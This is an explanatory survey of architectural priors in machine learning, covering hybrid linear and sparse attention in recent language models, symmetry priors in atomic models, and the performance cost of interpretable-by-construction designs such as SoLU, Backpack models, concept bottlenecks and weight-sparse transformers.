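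MiniMax's hybrid had also looked good in small tests, so the Kimi result alone could not show that the design would work at scale. Moonshot then scaled it up in Kimi K3, with 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers. K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while keeping everything it had read in a million-token context. Moonshot reports 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading proprietary models of the time. The models managed their contexts differently, and nobody has trained a full-attention K3 for comparison. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that linear hybrids can't handle searches with many steps.

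Alibaba's Qwen team made a similar choice. Raschka describes Qwen3-Next, which has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 full-attention layers, and a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that keeps the same three-to-one ratio.

### DeepSeek combines compression with selection

DeepSeek developed sparse attention over several models. The version it introduced in 2025, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, also uses an indexer, but this indexer selects individual tokens, while MiniMax's selects blocks. Selecting tokens is more precise, but blocks are faster to read because their contents are stored together in memory.

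*DeepSeek-V4* adds compression. Some layers merge each short run of tokens into a single entry and then select among the entries, while others compress the text much more heavily. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller V4 model, 21 layers select 512 entries and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1. With a million tokens of context, each of those 20 layers reads only about 7,800 entries.

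Kimi now combines linear and sparse attention. In K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, the 24 full-attention layers became DeepSeek-style sparse layers, which Raschka says select up to 2,048 positions for each token.

| Model | Cheaper layers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 (2025) | seven in eight, linear | one in eight |
| MiniMax-M2 (2025) | none | 62 |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 36 linear | 12 |
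| MiniMax-M3 (2026) | 57 sparse | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 69 linear | 24 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 69 linear, 24 sparse | none |

### What changed between the two waves

Longer contexts made efficient attention more worthwhile. Agents that work through a codebase or a long series of web pages can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens. Sun describes efficient attention as purely a way to save compute, and doubts that anyone with unlimited compute would use it. Kimi's higher scores suggest that the linear layers may also help a model learn, but a smaller study found no such benefit on short texts.

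In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with at most 0.5 billion parameters outside the token embeddings, in which full-attention layers alternated with cheaper ones. Three of the hybrids used sliding windows of different sizes, and three used linear attention or a close relative. On short texts, all the hybrids had almost the same loss as a model with only full attention. Their performance on long texts differed early in training but later converged.

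The hybrids relied mainly on their full-attention layers to find distant information. When Qiao and colleagues limited these layers to about 2,048 tokens, every hybrid became much worse at long texts. Limiting the other layers in the same way changed little, even when those layers used linear attention, whose state can in principle carry information from any distance. A hybrid can therefore still work when most of its layers are built on a wrong assumption, because the remaining layers are not.

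A hybrid with 128-token windows even developed long-range retrieval sooner than one with 2,048-token windows. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a large window supplies most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training puts less pressure on the full-attention layers to look further back. These models were tiny and half their layers used full attention, so the finding may not apply exactly to K3, where only a quarter did.

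The newer methods also fix less in advance. Reformer and Performer relied on random projections, and a sliding window selects tokens only by position. In the newer designs, training determines which blocks the indexer selects and how quickly each part of a linear state fades, although designers still limit a layer to reading 2,048 tokens.

Better software made the theoretical savings usable. FlashAttention had helped full attention compete with the first wave of cheaper methods, and MiniMax's sparse attention now reuses its basic method. Linear layers needed more new software. A normal cache keeps a separate entry for every token, so when prompts share an opening, a program can reuse the entries for that part. A linear layer overwrites its state as it goes, so the program has to save copies along the way. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes new memory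 management for K3's two kinds of stored information, and Kimi wrote its own prefix-caching software for the model.

K3.1 Pro goes beyond what Qiao and colleagues tested, because none of its layers can attend to the whole text at once. Its sparse layers can still select any earlier token, so the model depends on the indexer finding the right ones. As contexts grow, the indexer also takes up more of the compute. Qwen's newer sparse attention reduces the indexer's compute by compressing the text before scoring it, which brings back the risk that a single important token is lost in compression.

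## What separates the priors that lasted from those that did not?

Four properties could explain why developers kept some structural priors and dropped others: how hard the structure is to learn from data, whether its assumption is exactly true, whether the structure runs fast on available chips, and whether training can supply it instead. Each fits some of the cases from chess, speech, vision, chemistry and language, but each has clear exceptions.

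### How hard the structure is to learn

Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of each example a network would need to learn the symmetries of an atomic system. They assumed that moving an atom by about 0.1 ångströms can noticeably change the energy, so the copies have to cover the possible transformations at roughly that spacing.

For rotation, they assume that the farthest relevant atom is 4 ångströms from the central one, so it can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 4π × 4², or about 201 square ångströms. Dividing that area into squares 0.1 ångströms wide gives about 20,000 positions. For permutation, they count the orders in which a program could list 30 neighbouring atoms.

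| Symmetry | Copies needed | What recent atomic models do |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion (reflecting every atom through a central point) | 2 | some leave it out |
| Rotation | about 20,000 | several leave it out |
| Permutation of 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10^32 | nearly all build it in |
| Translation | no finite number | nearly all build it in |

The estimate matches what developers did, which was to relax the symmetries that need few copies and keep the others. But its figure for rotation counts only the directions in which the farthest atom can point. Turning the structure around that direction moves the other atoms, and covering those turns at the same spacing would multiply the count by up to 250, to about 5 million. Bigi and colleagues calculate that a million copies would be enough for translation in a repeating crystal with a 10-ångström cell, and they consider that impractical.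 Yet their PET model learned rotations well, so networks must need far fewer copies than this kind of counting implies.

The symmetries that are hardest to learn are also easy to build in. A network that adds up the contributions of neighbouring atoms is unaffected by their order, and one that uses relative positions is unaffected by translation. Exact rotational symmetry, however, requires special layers. Developers may therefore have relaxed rotational symmetry because it was harder to build in, rather than because it was easy to learn.

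Energy conservation doesn't fit the pattern. It requires that if moving atom A changes the force on atom B, moving B changes the force on A in a matching way. For 30 atoms, 4,005 pairs of numbers must agree. Bigi and colleagues give 8,010, which counts each pair twice. They know of no simple way to teach this constraint through augmentation, but several models drop it anyway because predicting forces directly is faster.

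A network can also learn a rule instead of memorising cases. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to sort three-dimensional objects into ten categories. It needed fewer copies of each object to learn to ignore translation than to learn to ignore rotation, the reverse of the order in the table. With 16 shifted copies of each object, it also handled larger shifts than any in its training data. Its attention selected one point as a reference, and the layer then in effect subtracted that point's position from the others, leaving only relative positions.

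The experiment shows that "no finite number" is too pessimistic when the architecture makes the right rule easy to express. However, sorting objects into ten categories takes much less precision than predicting forces, and translation was still the hardest basic symmetry to extend beyond the training range. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching and shearing, needed far more copies and still gave worse results.

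Learnability also helps explain some cases outside chemistry. Vision transformers learned the layout of images once they had enough training images, and language models learned grammar without a parser. Tokenisers are an exception, because most developers still use them even though byte models have learned their own way of grouping letters.

### Whether the assumption is true

A false hard constraint limits how accurate a model can become, so true assumptions should last longer. Some cases fit this pattern. Convolutions limited to nearby words scaled badly as a replacement for attention. The assumption that the order in which atoms are listed doesn't matter is true, and it is still built into nearly every atomic model.

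A prior's truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to last. The forces on a molecule do rotate with it, but the developers of AlphaFold 3 dropped that symmetry anyway. Tokenisation relies on the assumption that frequent strings are useful units, and it has lasted although that assumption is often wrong for tasks about individual letters. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a convolutional network, even though that architecture suited chess badly.

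An assumption can also be true of one kind of data and false of another. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. They changed the activation function, the simple curve that a network applies to individual numbers between its other operations. They first trained several models together on one dataset while adjusting a set of curves that the models shared. Then they froze the curves and trained new models with them from scratch, carrying over only 128 numbers from the first stage.

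The researchers trained more than 6,000 models, with 40 to 120 million parameters, on seven datasets of web text, encyclopedia articles, stories, Shakespeare, mathematics questions and two programming languages. Curves tuned on a dataset improved results on that dataset in all seven cases. They also ran the standard models with many random seeds to reduce the risk of mistaking lucky runs for real gains.

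The gains did not always transfer. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, while curves tuned on language roughly matched the standard ones on mathematics. Within mathematics, tuned curves raised accuracy by 1.3% for a model trained on all 56 types of question, and by 3.5% to 7.5% for models trained on a single type. Curves tuned on scrambled text worked very poorly, so the benefit depends on more than token frequency.

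This could explain why chess engines and molecular models keep specialised structure while the standard parts of language models assume so little. A general model learns from stories, code and equations together, and a prior that helps with one can hurt another. However, the curves came from training, so the study shows that specialised biases exist but doesn't show that people can guess them in advance. It also leaves open whether the gains last at scale. On a subset of the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.0% with four layers and from 88.4% to 89.7% with twelve. The gain was no smaller in the twelve-layer model, but both models were tiny.

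### Whether it runs fast on available chips

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are a major example. Their central ideas were decades old when graphics chips made large networks practical, and until then researchers had treated the approach as a failure.

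Hooker also discusses capsule networks, which have a built-in way of representing how an object is positioned, partly to handle rotation better than convolution does. They run acceptably on ordinary processors but badly on the chips that most laboratories use for neural networks, which are designed for large matrix multiplications. Some priors may therefore have lost for reasons other than merit. This complicates Sutton's lesson that methods able to use more computation win, because which methods can use it depends partly on the chips that companies decide to make.

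Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026) describe the same problem for rotational symmetry in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*. The special layers for this symmetry are poorly suited to matrix-multiplication hardware, and the networks often need careful tuning. They add that engineers' time is often the scarcest resource in large companies.

Some of this disadvantage in speed comes from the implementation, since better code alone made Equiformer considerably faster to train. When a method compares well by operation count but poorly by time, hardware and software are plausible causes.

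Hardware speed does not fully explain why some priors were abandoned. Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network that ran slower. Recurrent networks needed more arithmetic than transformers to reach the same loss, so hardware speed can't be the only reason transformers replaced them.

The hardware explanation is hard to test because nobody can rerun the past on different chips, a difficulty Hooker acknowledges. An architecture's success also shapes later hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lock in that architecture and leave alternatives, such as diffusion models for text, without efficient hardware. A prior that loses today could then fall further behind even if it would have worked better on chips designed for it.

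### Whether training can supply it instead

Developers can drop built-in structure more easily when they can provide it another way, such as through training data. AlphaFold 3 learned from randomly rotated proteins, Baidu's recogniser from speech with added noise, and TabPFN from artificial tables.

Researchers sometimes add structure back after removing it. Rezaee's review of 186 papers describes three fields in which researchers first relied on text-like input and then added a separate source of structure. One protein model gained tokens that describe three-dimensional shape. A system for tables gained attention over a graph of relationships. Chemistry systems regained graph tools because models that read molecules as text did not track rings and branches reliably. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has been "relocated rather than eliminated".

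Two recent studies tested how well data and extra computation can stand in for a symmetry. Both used very small networks.

### The exchange rate between symmetry and data

Theory predicts that a model with n built-in symmetries needs as little as 1/n as much training data as a model without them. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on an artificial problem with a known number of symmetries. Each example is a point on a flat ring, and its label alternates with its angle so that the pattern repeats n times around the ring, for n from 1 to 12.

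Adly compared five versions of a network with 1,185 parameters:

- a plain network
- the same network with a penalty on large parameters
- a symmetric version, which averages its outputs over n rotated copies of the point
- a version that averages over n copies rotated by the wrong angles
- a version that uses the rotated copies in training but sees only one copy at test time.

The study measured the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. It varied the amount of data, the random seed, the share of corrupted labels and n, for a total of 5,600 runs. If the theory holds, doubling n should double the symmetric network's advantage over the plain one, giving a log-log slope of 1.

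The measured slope was 1.28. At n = 12, the symmetric network needed 400 examples and the plain one needed 6,400, a factor of 16. But these estimates are uncertain. An interval that accounts for variation between runs goes from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced training sizes gave a slope of −0.82, with an even wider interval. In a replication with new random seeds, the symmetric network needed 1,600 examples at n = 12 instead of 400, and the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the accuracy target rose from 70% to 85%. The experiment supports the idea that a correct symmetry saves data, but it doesn't establish how much.

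The version with the wrong angles had a slope of −0.77. Adly describes it in the abstract as worse than having no constraint, but the interval for that comparison runs from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. The interval for the comparison between the wrong symmetry and the right one clearly excludes zero. Both of those versions average over the same number of copies, so the benefit comes from having the correct symmetry and not from averaging in general.

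When Adly had the network trained on rotated copies also average over rotated inputs at test time, its accuracy was identical to the symmetric network's throughout training, in all 245 comparisons. This was guaranteed, because the two versions then perform the same calculation.

Without averaging at test time, the same network never reached 80% accuracy in the main experiment when n was 3 or more. This result is weak evidence about ordinary data augmentation, which scores the output for each copy separately. Adly's training scored only the average of the outputs for all the copies, so the network was never trained to be right about a single copy.

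The exact match is also limited to networks that apply the symmetry only to their final output. Adly notes that it would not hold for networks whose internal layers are also equivariant, such as the leading symmetric models of atoms.

### Size and data as substitutes for symmetry

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, asked whether a larger plain network with more data could make up for orientations missing from its training. The networks learned to predict how simulated scenes change under a rule that is the same in every direction. The training data covered half of all rotations in two dimensions and rotations of up to 90° in three.

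Wang tried plain networks with up to 313 times as many parameters as the symmetric one, and training sets with up to 16 times as many scenes as the smallest, while keeping the number of training steps fixed. The table gives the error on orientations outside the training range divided by the error on those inside it, so 1 means the network does equally well on both. With full coverage, no orientations are outside the range, but the ratio still compares the same two sets.

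| Network | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry built in | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain, no augmentation | 67 | 951 |
| Plain, augmented with all rotations | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Plain, augmented with some rotations, smallest network and dataset | 29.8 | between 41 and 106 |
| Plain, augmented with some rotations, largest network and dataset | 48.9 | between 41 and 106 |

Adding parameters and scenes did not make up for the orientations missing from the training data. The ratio of error in new orientations to error in familiar ones rose from 29.8 to 48.9 because the larger network's error fell faster in familiar orientations, not because it did worse in new ones. The symmetric network's ratio of 1.00 follows from the mathematics, so it only confirms that the code works.

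The symmetric network was consistent across orientations but not especially accurate. In a related test with 512 training examples, its error was 0.43 in every orientation. A plain network with 7.4 times as many parameters had an error of 0.22 in orientations it had seen in training and 3.15 across all orientations. When training covered every rotation, the plain network became more accurate overall than the symmetric one once it had enough data.

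Wang lists two further limits: everything ran on a laptop, and the simulated worlds used the same mathematical building blocks as the symmetric network, which probably helped that network.

Softening the symmetry also had a drawback. Wang tested residual pathway priors, which add an unconstrained network to a symmetric one and penalise its use. When the simulated world partly broke the symmetry, the softest version fit familiar orientations hundreds of times better than the hard constraint did, but its error was 34 to 71 times as large in new orientations as in familiar ones. Wilson's case for soft preferences is strongest when the training data resembles the cases in which people will use the model.

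Test-time methods can restore much of the symmetry. Averaging a plain network over 60 rotations reduced the ratio in three dimensions to 1.16 but made predictions about 85 times slower. Rotating every input to a standard orientation first was much faster and nearly always exact. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain that this method can fail when a shape is a nearly perfect sphere with one tiny dent, because the dent determines the standard orientation. Smoothing out the dent and making another elsewhere barely changes the shape but rotates the whole input, so the prediction can jump.

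### Savings in learning and savings in running

The four properties don't reliably predict what happened to a prior, even in cases where the outcome is already known.

| Structural prior | Can models learn it from data? | Exactly true? | Fast to run? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of atoms doesn't matter | only with great difficulty | yes | yes | kept |
| Forces rotate with the molecule | yes | yes | often not | kept in some models, moved into the data in others |
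| Nearby pixels matter most | yes | no | yes | softened |
| Frequent strings are useful units of text | yes | no | yes | kept |
| Chess features have values that people can set | yes | no | yes | dropped |

The last three priors have the same entries but three different outcomes. One difference is whether a prior mainly reduces what the model has to learn or reduces the computation for each example. Priors that mainly reduce learning become less valuable as data grows, because the model can find the structure itself. Reducing the computation per example keeps saving money at every scale. Tokenisers, for instance, make text about four times shorter however much training data there is. Image patches, mixtures of experts and sparse attention also reduce computation per example, and developers of large models use all of them.

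This distinction has exceptions too. Hand-written chess evaluation was fast, but it was replaced because it was much less accurate than learned evaluation. Building rotational symmetry into a network often makes it slower, but this remains popular for predicting forces on atoms, where each training example requires a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation. Developers seem to weigh all of a prior's benefits against all of its drawbacks, and larger datasets reduce only one of those benefits, the ability to learn from less data. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few well-known cases, and other cases might show a different pattern.

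### How the record misleads

Histories of the field tend to focus on priors that famously failed. Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision, where learned systems dramatically outperformed hand-built ones. Few essays discuss priors that lasted, such as the mel scale in speech recognisers or weight sharing in vision transformers. A fairer count would follow every prior in common use in, say, 2012 to the present.

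New methods often get more tuning than the old ones they replace. Much of the vision transformer's early advantage over convolutional networks disappeared when researchers updated the convolutional networks' training and design. Comparisons can also favor the old method, as when the transformer audits tested new components with settings that suited the baseline.

Benchmarks can make general models look like better replacements for specialised ones than they are. Rezaee found that where researchers had directly tested whether language models matched specialised ones, the apparent ties had other causes, such as test questions in the training data or a separate tool doing the calculation. One team removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. But Rezaee selected the papers alone, and agreement with an independent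 rater was only moderate.

Most controlled tests are also small. Adly's networks had about a thousand parameters, Wang's largest had roughly a million, and those of Teney and colleagues had at most 120 million. Such tests can reveal a mechanism, but they can't locate a crossover at frontier scale.

People often decide what counts as a prior after they know the result. Sutton's essay is ambiguous about whether convolution counts as one. Lippmann and Hamprecht cite language models as a success for the bitter lesson, then point out that a transformer's attention has an exact permutation symmetry. The artificial tables used to train TabPFN could count as data or as human knowledge about tables. If every successful prior is reclassified as a "general method", no result could disprove the claim that priors don't last.

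The explanations were also developed after at least some of the results were known. Bigi and colleagues published their count of augmented copies after other developers had relaxed rotational symmetry, so the count fits a known pattern but did not predict it. Adly reports choosing the study's main measure after seeing the first results.

### Which findings hold up

A false hard constraint sets a minimum on a model's error. This is the most secure finding because it is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on tuning, scale or the choice of examples.

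There is also good evidence that a correct prior helps most when the training data leaves out some of the variation in the data the model is later used on. Vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks on small samples of a dataset but did better on larger samples. Augmentation removed the symmetric network's advantage for colliding objects when data was scarce. Wang, who favours built-in symmetry, also found that full augmentation nearly closed the gap between orientations. These results come from different teams and problems, and some go against the preferences of the researchers who reported them.

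Learned judgements beat hand-set ones by a wide margin where programs can generate or collect plenty of examples. Stockfish's network was about 90 rating points stronger than the hand-written evaluation from the start, so the gap between them can't be due only to later neglect of the hand-written one.

Large convolutional networks kept up with vision transformers, and Stockfish gained strength from new hand-designed inputs, so the evidence doesn't show that built-in knowledge always becomes a handicap. It also doesn't show that exact symmetry generally improves the scaling exponent, since the study with the largest effect compared networks that differed in many other ways. The hardware lottery probably partly explains which priors lasted, but for most abandoned priors nobody has separated the effect of the chips from the quality of the idea.

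## What does it cost to build a language model that people can read inside?

Designers added most of the structural priors described so far to make a system more accurate or less expensive. Some researchers instead restrict an architecture so that people can read the trained model's internal workings. A model built this way is interpretable by construction. Developers could inspect how it reached an answer instead of relying on the answer or the reasoning it writes out. The extra expense is an example of an alignment tax, the added expense or lost performance of an aligned system compared with the best unaligned alternative.

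Published measurements of four designs range from almost no more compute than an ordinary model to about 1,000 times as much. The designs that need less compute make only part of the model readable.

### Why one neuron can stand for many things

A transformer alternates attention steps with feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately. The numbers inside these layers are called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes the layers harder to read than if each responded to only one. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars.

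A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts. Training can give the concepts directions 120° apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the reading along A's direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a later step can treat as zero. If A and B appear together, each reading is only 0.5, but this rarely matters if most concepts are absent most of the time. The network can therefore keep the three concepts apart, but a person looking only at the first neuron can't, because all three concepts change its value.

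If this explanation is right, superposition is a useful form of compression, and a model that can't use it should perform worse at the same size.

### Softmax Linear Units

Anthropic's softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete. It replaces the usual activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax converts the layer's values into positive weights that sum to one, with most of the weight on the largest values. Multiplying each value by its weight leaves the input (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A concept spread evenly over four neurons therefore loses three-quarters of its strength, while one on a single neuron loses little, so training favours the single neuron.

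On its own, this change made models perform like standard models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding LayerNorm, a normalisation step, after SoLU. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models performed like standard models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

To measure readability, team members looked at the passages that a neuron responded to most strongly and spent a minute or two deciding whether a single concept explained at least 80% of those responses. They did not know which kind of model the neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the readable share rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer, 50-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The team judged 60 neurons from each model, so that difference is about five neurons and could easily be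 chance.

LayerNorm seems to have brought back the hidden concepts. It enlarges a layer's output again after SoLU has shrunk the whole output because the signal was spread out. One researcher tested this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak responses were much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the result is what superposition would produce. Elhage and colleagues warn that people who looked only at the values before LayerNorm could wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

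The team later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their readability test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly and several when it responds weakly. The near-zero loss is therefore the loss from making the strongest signals easier to read. The 30% to 50% loss is a better guide to how much is lost by suppressing superposition with this method.

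### Backpack language models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, made each word's contribution to a prediction readable. Their model predicts the next token in three steps:

1. It looks up 16 "sense vectors" for each token so far. A token has the same sense vectors wherever it appears.
2. An ordinary transformer reads the text and computes a weight for each sense vector.
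3. The model adds up the weighted sense vectors and converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

The total at position i is

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_(ℓij) C(x_j)_ℓ

where C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of token j and α_(ℓij) is its weight, which is never negative. Because the model only adds these vectors, researchers can convert a single one into scores and see which words it makes more likely. One sense of "science" favours "fiction" and "denial", and another favours "settled".

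Editing a sense vector changes predictions in a consistent direction in every context. For many job titles, sense 10 carried a gender stereotype. Hewitt and colleagues measured bias by dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other, so an unbiased model would score 1. Removing sense 10 from the job titles lowered the score from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning the amount removed for each job lowered it to 2.16. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer lowered its score only from 7.02 to 6.72.

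The comparisons below pair each Backpack with a transformer the same size as the one inside it. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Parameters (Backpack / transformer) | Perplexity (Backpack / transformer) | Grammar test, BLiMP (Backpack / transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million / 30 million | 31.5 / 34.4 | 75.6 / 77.8 |
| 100 million / 70 million | 23.5 / 24.5 | 76.2 / 80.4 |
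| 170 million / 124 million | 20.1 / 20.2 | 76.3 / 81.9 |

At the largest size, the Backpack had 37% more parameters than the transformer inside it and almost the same perplexity. It did better on the LAMBADA last-word test (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse on grammar, where its deficit widened from 2.2 to 5.6 points as the models grew. Its lead in perplexity nearly disappeared over the same range. Three small models are too few to establish a trend, but if this pattern continued, a larger Backpack would fall behind the transformer. Hewitt and colleagues say they could not test larger models and that it is uncertain whether the design scales.

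A Backpack also doesn't let people read the hardest part, the reason the model gave one word more weight than another. They can see what each word contributed, but the weights come from an ordinary transformer. Hewitt and colleagues don't describe their design as inherently interpretable, and they say they believe no architecture is.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a model base its predictions on concepts that people have named. In the version Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first estimates the concepts, and a second step predicts the answer from those estimates alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct the estimate and get a new prediction.

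Someone has to label the concepts in the training data. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that the expert labour this takes has limited the adoption of concept bottleneck models. Automating the labelling has helped. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that can generate text as well as classify it, and handles datasets of over 500,000 samples without using GPT-4 to label the concepts.

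Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a much larger model of this kind, with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from June, explains how it works:

1. Before training, an automatic labeller marks which of about 33,000 named concepts appear in each short passage of the training text.
2. A transformer computes a vector h for each position in the text.
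3. A concept module estimates which named concepts are present and adds up their learned vectors to get k. It does the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, which emerge during training, to get u.
4. The module calculates the remainder that the concepts leave out, ε = h − k − u.
5. The model predicts tokens from the sum k + u + ε.

The prediction step is linear, so every token's score splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and the remainder.

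But k + u + ε always equals h, because the remainder is defined as the part of h that the concepts don't capture. The module therefore doesn't limit what the finished model can compute. Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it, so the bottleneck is a soft preference rather than a hard constraint like Koh's. The company also tried removing the remainder entirely, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

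In the finished model, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. This includes unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts with readable labels is smaller.

### What Steerling's scaling curves show

Guide Labs says the concept module adds a small overhead that stays fixed as the model scales. The module's share of the parameters does fall, from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the transformer grows.

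The evidence about loss is weaker. Guide Labs trained models with and without the module, but the standard models used at most about 10^20 FLOPs, while Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22. The large overhead in the smallest models also distorts the fitted curves. For models that predict from left to right, the estimated loss that no model can remove is 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. That loss should depend on the text, which was the same for both, so the fits are a poor basis for comparing the two designs at larger scales.

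At full scale, Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size trained on roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the others ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. It beat Llama 2 overall because of a large lead in mathematics, but it averaged 61.8% on the other five tests, compared with 64.0% for Llama 2. The models had different training data, so these scores can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. They show that a model with such a module can be reasonably capable, at least by the standards of 2023 and 2024.

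The named concepts also let users steer the model by strengthening or weakening a concept. A language model rated how strongly the resulting text expressed a chosen concept and how well it read, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering the final model gave a combined score of 1.15. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16, measured before the last stage of training. This test doesn't show an advantage over prompting, but steering may still be useful for suppressing a concept, or where users can't trust the model to follow instructions.

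A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's activations to match labels could make it look readable even if the labelled concepts don't drive its decisions. The exact split of the scores doesn't rule this out, because the remainder always brings the total back to h, and a different set of concept vectors would give a different but equally exact split. Dropping the remainder during training should give the concepts some influence, because the model then has to predict without it.

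Another difficulty is concept leakage, in which the activation of a named concept carries information beyond what its name describes. Early in training, Guide Labs limited leakage by often replacing the model's estimates with the correct labels, but it phased this out by the end of training. Even with perfect labels, the module would show which concepts affected a prediction but not how the transformer arrived at them.

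### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI held most of the weights at zero across nearly the whole of a transformer, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

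The researchers trained the sparse models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tests in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same loss.

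One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, using only nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
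3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. To judge how deeply a list is nested, the model averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible description of a neuron would be, because the prediction could have been wrong.

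### The compute penalty for sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as dense models of the same ability. If the removable part of the loss falls as compute grows, with the exponent of about 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues, switching to sparse weights without raising the compute budget would multiply that part of the loss by 2 to 2.8.

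Part of the penalty comes from the hardware, because scattered zeros break up the solid blocks of numbers that graphics chips multiply fastest. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to recover some of the loss. But even a custom chip would need extra space to wire up irregular connections, so they believe sparse models can never run as efficiently as dense ones on any chip.

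The trade-off between circuit size and loss improved with model size. When the researchers removed more connections from a model of fixed size, its circuits shrank but its loss rose. When they enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, its circuits shrank and its loss fell. But they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

More complex tasks also produced messier circuits. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those of the bracket circuit have 283. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day, even though the team had picked ones that looked simple. Freezing the parts outside a circuit at their averages is a fairly lenient test. The circuits do not fully pass a stricter one, which replaces those averages with other values the parts normally take.

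A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. The dense models included Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million parameters, so this work also provides little evidence about large models.

### Bridges to ordinary models

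Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the finished dense model and add "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each attention step and each feedforward layer. Besides predicting text well, the training mainly requires that the translated activations match those of the other model, and that a run that starts in one model and switches to the other partway through gives nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone.

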